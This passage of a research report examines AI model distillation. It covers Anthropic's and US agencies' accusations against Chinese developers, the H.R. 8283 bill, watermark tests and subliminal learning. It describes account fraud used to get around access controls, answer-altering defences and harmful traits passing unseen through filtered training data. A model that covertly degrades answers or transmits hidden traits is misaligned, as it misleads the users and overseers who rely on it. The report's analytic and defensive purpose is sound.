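|---|---|---|
| True descendants | 20 | 20 × 0.95 = 19 |
| Other models | 9,980 | 9,980 × 0.01 ≈ 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 119 |

The fingerprint correctly flags 19 descendants but also flags about 100 unrelated models, so only 16 per cent of its flags are right. It is accurate on each model, but unrelated models outnumber descendants by about 500 to 1, so even a low false-alarm rate produces more wrong flags than right ones. At the same rate, about 1 per cent, a search of 2 million models would wrongly flag about 20,000.

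Checking every flagged model with a second fingerprint could make the flags much more reliable. If the second fingerprint were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, about 18 descendants and one unrelated model would remain flagged, so about 95 per cent of the flags would be right. But the errors may not be independent. Both fingerprints could wrongly flag a model that shares a public ancestor with the protected one, because the two models are similar even though neither descends from the other.

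Mapping how all the models on a site are related is harder than searching for one model's descendants. Casper and colleagues estimate that current methods would need millions of comparisons to map Hugging Face, with potentially thousands of new models arriving each day. Faster computers would speed up the search, but they wouldn't fix the methods' other limits. Casper and colleagues note that existing methods largely neglect merged models and distillation between different architectures, and can't accurately measure how much each parent contributed.

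A site that removed every flagged model in the 10,000-model example would take down about five unrelated models for each true descendant. It would do better to ask the uploaders for training records and restrict a model only if those records or a closer check of the weights confirmed the link. An uploader who had kept the original checkpoint and training logs could answer quickly, which gives honest developers a reason to keep them.

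## Distillation campaigns against commercial models, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to the answers. A competitor can collect those answers and train a student model on them. In February 2026, all three companies said they had been victims of this, according to Lawfare. Google described one attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini.

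### Anthropic's account

Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get around this restriction. The accounts generated more than 16 million exchanges, each consisting of a prompt and Claude's reply.

| Developer | Exchanges | Skills targeted |
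|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | using software tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and coordinating software tools |

MiniMax generated nearly four-fifths of the traffic and DeepSeek about 1 per cent. The accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach. The developers used resellers, who spread the traffic over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. Anthropic therefore looked for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of similar prompts aimed at one narrow skill.

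The simplest way for a student model to learn from such exchanges is to imitate the replies. Anthropic says DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which gives a student worked solutions to learn from. In other tasks, Claude graded answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use these grades in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards answers that score well. The student then learns from Claude's judgement without training on Claude's text, so searching its training files for Claude's sentences might find nothing.

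DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distill its own R1 model into smaller Qwen and Llama models. The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek are modest by comparison but could still help with a narrow skill. The 13 million attributed to MiniMax would be ample for fine-tuning if the replies were good.

### From collected answers to a trained model

An accusation of distillation combines several claims, and the evidence becomes weaker further down the list:

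| Claim | Evidence in Anthropic's account |
|---|---|
| The accounts sent these prompts | Anthropic's own records |
| A particular developer controlled them | network addresses, details attached to requests, reports from other companies |
| The developer wanted training data | repetitive prompts, high volume, timing |
| A particular model learned from the replies | mostly indirect |
| The model owes much of its ability to them | no measurement |

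The first claim is strong because Anthropic ran the service that answered the prompts. The second is plausible. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. But its description doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders have to trust its analysis.

The MiniMax campaign is the strongest evidence for the third claim. Anthropic detected it before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. A company that only wanted to compare products would have little reason to send 13 million prompts, so collecting training data is the most likely explanation.

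The fourth claim needs different evidence because Anthropic's records end when the reply leaves its service. The developer might then train on the reply, use it to test another model, or discard it. Training records could settle whether the developer trained on it, and so might a test that finds traces of the teacher model in the student model.

Anthropic's fifth claim is that the apparent progress of these developers depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. This is even harder to verify, because a student model known to have trained on Claude's replies might have learned the same skills from other data. To measure what the replies contributed, someone would have to train the model again without them. Anthropic uses the claim to argue for restricting chip exports, since large-scale distillation also needs advanced chips. It competes with these companies and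 has long supported the restrictions, so this claim deserves more caution than its report of what it saw on its own service.

### The advisory's teachers and students

Three US government agencies made broader accusations on 8 September 2026, a date given by MeriTalk. They were the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and says they have collected billions of tokens since at least late 2024. It pairs most of them with specific students:

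| Company | Students named | Examples of teachers named |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1, V3 | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2, Kimi K3 | GPT-4o for K2, Claude Fable 5 for K3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen family | Claude 4 models, GPT-5 |
| MiniMax | M2 | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro |
| StepFun | Step 4 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 |

The agencies say that the sixth company, Z.AI, had distilled billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data by mid-2026, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

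The advisory goes further than Anthropic by identifying which models learned from which teachers. However, its entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot don't explain how the agencies established these links. The agencies may have intelligence they can't publish. The advisory also concludes from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the companies' development work. Scale alone doesn't show this, because a company can collect far more data than it uses.

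Release dates raise a more specific problem. The advisory says DeepSeek distilled 12 named models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of those teachers were available:

| Teacher | Public release | First R1, January 2025 | R1 update, late May 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | possible | possible | possible |
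| GPT-4o | May 2024 | possible | possible | possible |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | no | possible | possible |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | late May 2025 | no | very unlikely | possible |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | no | no | possible |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | no | no | possible |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | no | no | possible |

The agencies may be using "R1" and "V3" for whole series, including later updates. That would explain most of the list, since DeepSeek kept updating V3 throughout 2025. It wouldn't explain the stated period, because GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were released after mid-2025. Either the campaign lasted longer than the advisory says or the advisory misidentifies some of the teacher models.

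The same problem affects the advisory's criticism of DeepSeek's costs. The advisory calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading for leaving out the true cost of data obtained through distillation. That figure comes from the technical report on the original V3. Of the teachers in the table, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available when DeepSeek trained that model, so the later ones can't have contributed to it.

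The advisory has smaller oddities too. MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, a month before Gemini 3 Pro came out, so if the link between them is right, the advisory must mean a later version of M2. It also lists "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", but OpenAI used names such as GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano. Its list of Moonshot's teacher models includes gpt-oss-20b, but OpenAI has published that model's weights for anyone to use, so training on its answers doesn't bypass access controls.

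These errors make the advisory poor evidence for any particular link between models in a derivation graph, though they don't show that the campaigns never happened. To support a link, the agencies would need to give the exact version of the student model, the dates when the answers were collected and some evidence that the student was trained on them.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

The argument became public in July 2026, after Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials were finding "watermarks" of American language models in many Chinese ones (Fedasiuk, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, 2026). The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had built a sophisticated platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model without being detected. According to the September advisory, Moonshot also used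 a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3.

A collection platform is evidence that Moonshot gathered answers, and a watermark could be evidence that it trained on them, depending on what Bessent meant. Strictly, a watermark is a pattern that a developer deliberately puts in its model's answers, and a student model trained on those answers may reproduce it. Bessent may have meant something looser, such as a student's habit of calling itself Claude, but a student could also pick up that habit from Claude's answers on public websites, even if its developer never used Claude. He was also speaking about many Chinese models, so his remark doesn't establish anything about K3 in particular.

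Anthropic published Fable 5's system card, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, on 9 June 2026, about six weeks before the dispute. Six weeks seems too short for Fable's answers to have shaped most of K3's training, but it is long enough for a late round of fine-tuning, especially if Moonshot could redirect its queries as quickly as MiniMax reportedly did.

Fedasiuk supports punishing fraud but argues that US officials shouldn't treat distillation itself as an offence, since American developers routinely distil their own models. He also thinks a ban would be unenforceable, because any legitimate customer can turn saved answers into training data. Others focus more on the benefits of Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that beat American ones on price.

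China had already rejected the general accusation in April, when its embassy called a White House memorandum about Chinese distillation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In July, Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* cited a Financial Times report that Beijing was considering limiting foreign access to technology from leading Chinese developers. The export rules China proposed in October, described earlier, would impose such limits.

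### Blocking accounts and altering answers

A developer's quickest response is to close the accounts it suspects, but this protects only future answers, and replacement accounts make it less effective. Anthropic found one reseller's network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with distillation traffic mixed among ordinary customers' requests.

The agencies recommend three measures:

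- detect suspicious prompts, accounts and patterns of use
- subtly alter answers to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training
- share information among model developers, cloud companies and resellers

Sharing information should help companies counter a distillation campaign that uses several services, because each company sees only part of the traffic. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information for this purpose.

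Altering answers can do more than closing an account, because it can reduce the quality of a student model the developer will never see. But the detector will sometimes flag an honest customer, such as a hospital testing thousands of similar questions. If the developer subtly changes the answers, the hospital may rely on errors it has no reason to suspect. Leaving out the reasoning steps would be safer, since the customer can see that they are missing. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that make answers less useful for distillation without worsening the service for legitimate customers.

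*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes further measures that Anthropic introduced in October. One stops users from editing the history of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic also strengthened the separation between its models.

### The White House memorandum

In April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued NSTM-4, the memorandum that the Chinese embassy rejected. The memorandum accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios argued that distillation lets foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, and that it can remove safeguards.

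The government planned to share information about the campaigns with American companies and help them coordinate their defences. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, it was also exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Lawfare doubted that the plan would worry Chinese developers. These steps could make distillation more expensive, but they don't restrict student models that already exist.

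According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), the memorandum also described existing computer fraud and trade secret laws as inadequate for dealing with large-scale extraction. This is the main argument for a new law.

### What H.R. 8283 would punish

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced H.R. 8283 on 15 April 2026. U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) protects "closed-source" models owned by Americans, meaning models whose owners keep the weights private and control access through contracts and their own services. It defines a model extraction attack roughly as follows:

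```
unauthorised extraction of a closed-source model's capabilities
to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model,
where the querying does at least one of these:
    gets around access, identity or location controls
    uses false or unauthorised credentials
    breaks terms that specifically forbid training on outputs
```

Officials may infer the purpose from the circumstances, including the number and timing of the queries, the use of coordinated accounts, and a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic relied on much the same signs. The bill doesn't require officials to show that a finished model contains anything learned from the answers.

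Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the government would have to identify foreign attackers and the sellers of fraudulent accounts. Three consequences could follow:

1. The government would publish a list of people and companies that had carried out attacks in the past year.
2. A committee would vote on whether to add offenders to the Commerce Department's Entity List. American exporters need a licence to send controlled goods to companies on this list.
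3. The President could block transactions in any of their property that was in the United States or held by an American.

The Entity List could seriously threaten companies that need American chips. As of May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved 75,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Alibaba, but none had shipped (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But as introduced, the bill seems to require the vote only for offenders identified after the first assessment. The campaigns of 2024 to 2026 could therefore lead to sanctions without triggering the vote, although the department could still list the companies behind them under its existing powers.

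The definition depends on how a developer obtained the answers, so the bill often diverges from the derivation graph:

| Case | Model extraction attack? | Consequences under the bill? |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company uses false accounts and trains on the answers | yes | yes |
| It trains on answers from gpt-oss, whose weights are public | no | no |
| It trains on a closed model's answers that someone else has published | probably not, since it made no queries | probably not |
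| It trains on Kimi K3's answers | no | no |
| An American company breaks a closed model's terms by training on its answers | yes | no, because they apply to foreign attackers |
| A French researcher breaks the same terms for a small study | yes, if read literally | possible |

The third and fourth cases show an easy way around the bill. If one company collects answers and publishes them, a second can train a student model on them without querying the teacher. That student has the same ancestry as one trained directly, but the bill would punish at most the first company. Extending the bill to the second company would risk the label creep described earlier for models trained on synthetic text.

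### The effect on research

The French researcher shows why critics think the definition is too broad. Experts cited by 何 worry that private terms of service are an unclear basis for government sanctions, because they differ between companies and can change often. The experts want the bill to cover only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also want a public summary of the evidence for each name on the list, because the government might otherwise rely too much on what AI companies report. Finally, they want explicit protection for open-source development and safety research.

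Supporters can point out that the bill doesn't count training as an attack if it complies with the owner's terms or has the owner's permission. The bill also describes authorised training as a legitimate research method, and it exempts people who only help others reach the internet for free expression. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill, argues that it closes a loophole that lets China get around chip controls by distilling American models instead of training its own.

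The exclusion addresses the worry about ordinary commercial distillation, but it gives model owners a lot of control over independent research. A researcher who wants to train a small program to detect a model's biases might need permission from the company whose model they are criticising. The critics' narrower definition seems better. The bill would still cover the campaigns that Anthropic described, which involved both fraudulent accounts and systematic extraction. It would miss some cases in which a foreign company used a genuine account and only broke the terms of service, but the model's owner could still close the account or sue for breach of contract.

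### The bill's status in December 2026

The House Committee on Foreign Affairs approved an amended version of H.R. 8283 on 22 April by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* and the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The budget office estimated that the bill would cost $35 million to carry out up to 2031. In June, Huizenga proposed adding the bill to a larger package. His version, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would put the Commerce Department in charge of the assessment and the public list instead of the State Department.

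The bill appears not to have become law by early December. Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. The annual defence bill offered another route, but Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the measures congressional leaders agreed to attach to it concern chips and chip-making equipment. If H.R. 8283 doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Huizenga is a Republican.

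The government already has some of the powers the bill describes. Bessent said in July that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for companies whose distillation amounted to theft (Güldoğan, 2026, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*). According to Zhou, by mid-October the government had not added any Chinese developer of open-weight models to the Entity List over distillation.

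Representatives from both parties introduced another bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, in late October. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology 180 days to work with companies on a definition of distillation attacks and voluntary standards for preventing them, according to The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026).

### Whether anything restricts the student

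None of the measures aimed at distillation directly restricts the distilled model:

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Closing accounts | in use | future access |
| Altering answers | recommended by the agencies | future training data |
| NSTM-4 | issued in April | information shared among defenders |
| Entity List | available under existing law | exports to the maker |
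| H.R. 8283 | apparently not passed | the maker, account sellers and their property |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | introduced in October | definitions and voluntary standards |

Sanctions might affect a student model indirectly. If the President blocked Moonshot's property, an American company could probably no longer pay Moonshot to run K3. It is less clear whether the company could keep using weights it had already downloaded, because that depends on whether Moonshot still has a legal interest in the copy. H.R. 8283 doesn't address the question and, unlike the FTC's orders, doesn't require anyone to delete a model.

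Some lawmakers want to restrict models based on where they were developed. The China FIREWALL Act, H.R. 10670, would bar Chinese open-weight models from US government devices and stop agencies buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The ban would cover these models even if their developers had never distilled an American model, and it would not cover an American model distilled from Claude in breach of Anthropic's terms. It would be harder to apply to the models that NVIDIA, an American company, made from Chinese Qwen weights, because agencies would need a definition of derivation to decide whether those models were covered.

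## Experiments on tracing a distilled model to its teacher

The weight fingerprints described earlier show a distilled student as unrelated to its teacher. *modelDNA* (2026), a tool that compares weights, calls distillation "invisible to weight forensics by construction". A trace of the teacher can reach the student only through the training text, and must then show up in the student's answers alongside everything the student learned elsewhere.

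### A watermark in the choice of words

A developer can plant a trace by watermarking its model's answers. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues tested one such design in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024). A secret key and the last two tokens select a "green list", a random-looking quarter of the vocabulary, and the software raises the score of every green token before the model picks the next token. The list changes with the preceding tokens, so the text doesn't favour any word overall.

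In their tests the software added 3 to each green token's score, which multiplies its odds against the other tokens by e³, or about 20. If the green tokens had a 25 per cent chance between them before, they now have

```
(0.25 × 20) / (0.25 × 20 + 0.75) ≈ 0.87
```

The effect is much smaller where the model is almost certain of the next token, as in the middle of a familiar name.

Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens. Let N be the number of tokens, G the number of green ones and γ the share of the vocabulary on each list, here 0.25. The test statistic is

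```
z = (G − γN) / √(N × γ × (1 − γ))
```

The z-score is the number of standard deviations between the observed count of green tokens and the expected count. If 110 of 200 tokens are green, the expected count is 50 and the standard deviation is 6.1, then z is (110 − 50) / 6.1, or 9.8. A score that high would almost never happen by chance.

A student trained on watermarked answers picks up a much weaker bias. Suppose 26 per cent of its tokens are green:

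| Tokens tested | Green tokens expected | Green tokens found | z | Probability of so many by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 52 | 0.3 | about 40% |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 2,600 | 2.3 | about 1% |
| 100,000 | 25,000 | 26,000 | 7.3 | under 1 in a trillion |

These probabilities assume that every token is a separate piece of evidence. A student that repeats one phrase a thousand times would break that assumption, so Sander and colleagues count each combination of a token and its predecessors only once. They also skip combinations that the student could have copied from a watermarked prompt.

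### Radioactive text

Sander and colleagues call watermarked text "radioactive" if it leaves a detectable trace in a model trained on it. They had a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model write 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens in total. They then trained a Llama student of the same size on mixtures of watermarked and ordinary text. When 5 per cent of the text was watermarked, the test for this trace gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵, so a model with no exposure to the watermark would produce such a result less than once in 100,000 tests. The student's average benchmark score was 15.9, against 15.8 for a student trained on no watermarked text, so the scores would not have alerted its developer to the watermark.

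This result required access to the student's output probabilities. The investigators fed the student watermarked text and checked whether its predictions favoured green tokens. A student learns the bias towards green tokens only for token sequences in its training text, because the green list that follows one pair of tokens can't be used to predict the list that follows another. An investigator who sees only the student's answers can test for the bias only where those sequences happen to appear, so the signal is weaker.

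Records of the teacher's answers make the test far more sensitive. Sander and colleagues kept the watermarked share of the training text at 5 per cent and varied how much of the teacher's recorded output the student had used:

| Share of recorded answers that the student trained on | Typical p-value |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1% | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 5% | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 10% | below 10⁻³⁰ |

A developer that has linked certain accounts to a competitor, as Anthropic says it has, could therefore test with the answers it sent to those accounts instead of a sample of all its traffic. It would need to have watermarked those answers when it sent them.

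### How much of the mark survives

Some newer watermarks use the key only to determine which of the likely tokens the model picks. They don't raise any token's probability, so the text keeps its normal quality. The older test has difficulty detecting these watermarks, especially when the teacher nearly always picks its most likely token, because the key then affects few choices.

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed a more sensitive test for an investigator who can read only the suspect's answers:

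1. The investigator collects the suspect's answers to a set of questions. The teacher answers other questions on the same subject under its real key, and again under many decoy keys that it has never used for customers.
2. For each collection, the investigator calculates how the weights of a small separate model would have to change to make those answers more likely. This gives one direction of change for the suspect and one for each key.
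3. The investigator removes the directions that unwatermarked models also produce, since these reflect the subject and format of the answers.
4. The investigator ranks the keys by how closely their remaining directions match the suspect's.

If the suspect never learned from the watermarked answers, the real key is no more likely than any decoy to come first. The p-value is

```
p = (1 + decoys that score at least as high as the real key) / (1 + all decoys)
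```

With 999 decoys, first place gives a p-value of 0.001.

The main experiment used 1,200 students trained on mathematical reasoning from one 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The students in the study covered 24 architectures, with 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters. The table shows the share detected when each test wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of other models:

| Preceding tokens used by the watermark | New test | Older test |
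|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 29% |
| 3 | 45% | 1.3% |

The mark remained detectable after quantisation, pruning and reinforcement learning. Further training on unwatermarked text made it harder to find in the student's answers, but it was still easy to detect in the weights. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) had reported a similar result: students that had learned to write watermarked text lost the ability when fine-tuned on normal text. Paraphrasing can also weaken planted marks. A negative result is therefore poor evidence that a developer didn't distil the teacher, and it applies only to the subject tested.

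A positive result in a large search may also be false. In the earlier example of 10,000 public models with 20 true descendants, the new test at its better detection rate would find about 16 of the descendants and wrongly flag about 10 other models.

According to Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released since August 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights in July, so the watermark can't show whether K3 was trained on Claude's output.

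### Making answers harder to learn from

*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a way to make a teacher's written reasoning less useful as training data. The developer uses a smaller model, called a proxy student, to estimate which tokens would make a student worse at some task if it trained on them. The teacher then chooses its next token from adjusted scores:

```
adjusted score = teacher's score + λ × estimated damage to the proxy student
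```

A larger λ gives more protection but makes the text less like what the teacher would normally write. On two sets of problems, students learned significantly less from the altered reasoning than from ordinary reasoning when the teacher was equally accurate in both cases.

Measuring only the teacher's accuracy can overlook much of the harm to customers. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports that the altered reasoning sometimes switched to another language after an English question and still ended in the correct answer. This may not matter to customers who only want the answer, but it makes the product worse for those who read the reasoning to check it.

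Odd passages also alert the distiller, who may throw the altered answers away. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) therefore changes only short, influential parts of the reasoning and tries to keep the rest coherent. Even then, the protection may not survive reinforcement learning, as *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes.

A developer can use a proxy student to leave a stronger mark instead. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) uses one to favour marks that a student is likely to learn. The researchers trained students on text marked with either this method or an ordinary green-list watermark, varying the strength of the marks. Both methods used the same key and detection test. At a given quality of text, the new method left a more detectable mark in the students. Stronger marks still made the text less natural, as measured by the probability that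 the unaltered teacher assigned to it.

Watermarking answers seems better than spoiling them, because a developer can apply a quality-preserving watermark to every customer's answers without first guessing who is distilling. But a watermark only provides evidence after the distillation, and the competitor still has the distilled model.

### Comparing behaviour when nobody planted a mark

If the teacher's answers had no watermark, an investigator can test whether the suspect resembles the teacher more than other models do. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) does this with a type of model that sends each token to a few of its many internal modules, called experts. The investigator trains one copy of such a model to imitate the suspect and another to imitate the teacher, then compares which experts the two copies use.

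The test requires only text from the teacher and the model being checked. With DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, it correctly classified every version of a small model called OLMoE. On programming tasks, however, the distilled versions were only 11 to 12 per cent closer to the teacher than the others. These results come from versions of one small model, so they don't show how often the test would wrongly flag unrelated models on a public site as distilled from the teacher.

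*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) uses the student's weights to help generate test questions, but doesn't need the teacher's weights or the training data. *TokenPrint* (2026) runs each model 250 times and maps which ones produce similar outputs, even if they share no weights. The paper presents the map as a source of leads for more specific tests.

Resemblance is weak evidence of distillation because related models can be alike beforehand. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) used a Llama model to pick out the teacher's answer from pairs of answers by two Qwen models, a teacher and a student. The Llama model's advantage over guessing was 0.158 before the student trained on the teacher's answers and 0.081 afterwards. Distillation roughly halved the advantage, but it was already small. An investigator who saw only the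 trained student could easily mistake the original resemblance for evidence of copying.

### Innocent explanations for a match

Even a correct match may have an innocent explanation. Omar may have trained his model on public web pages that contain a watermarked chatbot's answers, or on examples written by paid workers who used the chatbot without telling him. Sander and colleagues mention the second possibility, and their result at 5 per cent shows that a small share of watermarked text can be enough for detection.

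The watermark test would correctly show that Omar's model learned from the chatbot's text, but it wouldn't show who collected the text or whether Omar knew where it came from. Under H.R. 8283, the distillation bill described earlier, those facts could determine whether sanctions apply.

Similar behaviour has more possible causes when there is no watermark. The suspect and the supposed teacher may share a base model, have trained on the same public datasets, or both have learned from a third model. Investigators should test several candidate teachers and include models released before the supposed teacher as controls. If those older models also seem to match the supposed teacher, the test is detecting something other than distillation.

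*RedAct* (2026) plants marks in records of an AI agent's work and sets out controls for testing whether a student model carries them. A valid test should be positive for a marked student with the right key. It should be negative for an unmarked student with that key, and for the marked student with a wrong key or no key. *RedAct* treats a match as evidence that someone reused the material, not as proof of ownership.

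A developer could narrow down the source by giving each customer a separate watermark key. A match with one customer's key would then point to answers sent to that account, although someone else could have trained on them if the customer had published them. The developer would also need a stricter threshold for a match, because testing 1,000 keys on a model that wasn't trained on its answers, and accepting any p-value of 0.001 or less, would produce about one false match on average.

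### A preference passed on through numbers

A student can also learn something from its teacher that doesn't appear to be in the training text at all. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Their basic experiment went as follows:

1. They told a language model that it loved owls. This model was the teacher.
2. They asked it to continue short lists of numbers.
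3. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), this removed 23 to 38 per cent of the data.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never saw the instruction about owls.
5. They asked the student to name its favourite animal.

*You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the students chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Preferences also passed through computer code and written mathematical reasoning. In a more worrying version, Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned the teacher to behave harmfully. Its number lists passed on the harmful behaviour even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations.

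Gisler and colleagues found the same effect in ordinary prose. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student, and had a teacher that loved one animal paraphrase sentences about unrelated subjects. A second model checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning. They then trained students on 10,000 examples and compared them with students of a neutral teacher:

| Teacher's favourite animal | Increase in the student's preference, in percentage points |
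|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 |
| Owl | 3.6 (not statistically significant) |
| Elephant | 2.6 |
| Wolf | 2.1 |

The teacher model that preferred dolphins paraphrased sentences that insulted them. After training on these paraphrases, the student model's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points, although an inspector reading the data would expect it to fall.

Skills can also pass between models in this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that could count letters in words with 97.6 per cent accuracy answered 11,000 unrelated requests. A student with the same base model got better at counting letters after training on those answers, though it remained far behind the teacher. A control student trained on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6 per cent. A Nemotron student scored 9.5 per cent, practically the same as its control's 9.3 per cent.

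### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. It assumes that the teacher and student start from identical weights, the teacher has taken one small training step, and the student takes a small step towards matching the teacher's outputs. Under these assumptions, the student's weights can't move in the opposite direction to the teacher's, whatever inputs the student trains on.

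A model with two weights, a and b, shows why. Suppose its preference for owls is 3a + b, and the number it writes in reply to a certain prompt is a + 2b. Training changes each weight in proportion to that weight's effect on the target. A training step to increase the teacher's preference for owls therefore raises a by 3 and b by 1. This increases the preference by 10 and the number it writes by 5.

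The student starts with the original weights and trains only to match the number. With a step size of 0.1, *a* rises by 0.1 × 5 × 1 = 0.5 and *b* rises by 0.1 × 5 × 2 = 1. The student's liking for owls rises by 3 × 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, although its training never involved owls.

In general, let Δ be the teacher's change in weights, J a table of how much each weight affects each output, and s the step size. For small steps,

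```
student's change      =  s × Jᵀ × J × Δ
student's change · Δ  =  s × |J × Δ|²  ≥ 0
```

A square can't be negative, so the student either moves at least partly in the teacher's direction or doesn't move along it at all. This holds for any inputs, so filtering the text doesn't remove the guarantee.

The argument fails if the student and teacher start with different weights. Suppose another student's number is a − 2b and its liking for owls is a + 3b. If its number is also 5 too low, the same training raises a by 0.5 and lowers b by 1, so its liking for owls falls by 2.5. With other weights, its liking for owls could have risen.

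In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a small image classifier with extra outputs that played no part in its training. If a student shared the teacher's starting weights, it learned to recognise handwritten digits by matching only those extra outputs on images of random noise. Li and colleagues note that the exact guarantee fails over many training steps but argue that part of the alignment persists.

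### Students with a different base model

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when teacher and student had different base models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, looked harder for it, using small models whose starting weights and training order they could vary separately. They counted how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did:

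| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Subliminal traits can transfer between models that don't share a base model, but the transfer is usually far weaker. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. Subliminal traits are therefore a poor way to trace a competitor's student, which will often have its own base model. The risk of transfer is greater when a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a closely related one.

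Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect also depends on LoRA, the adapter design described earlier. They found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights, and that it usually disappeared when the instructions at the start of the prompt differed between training and testing.

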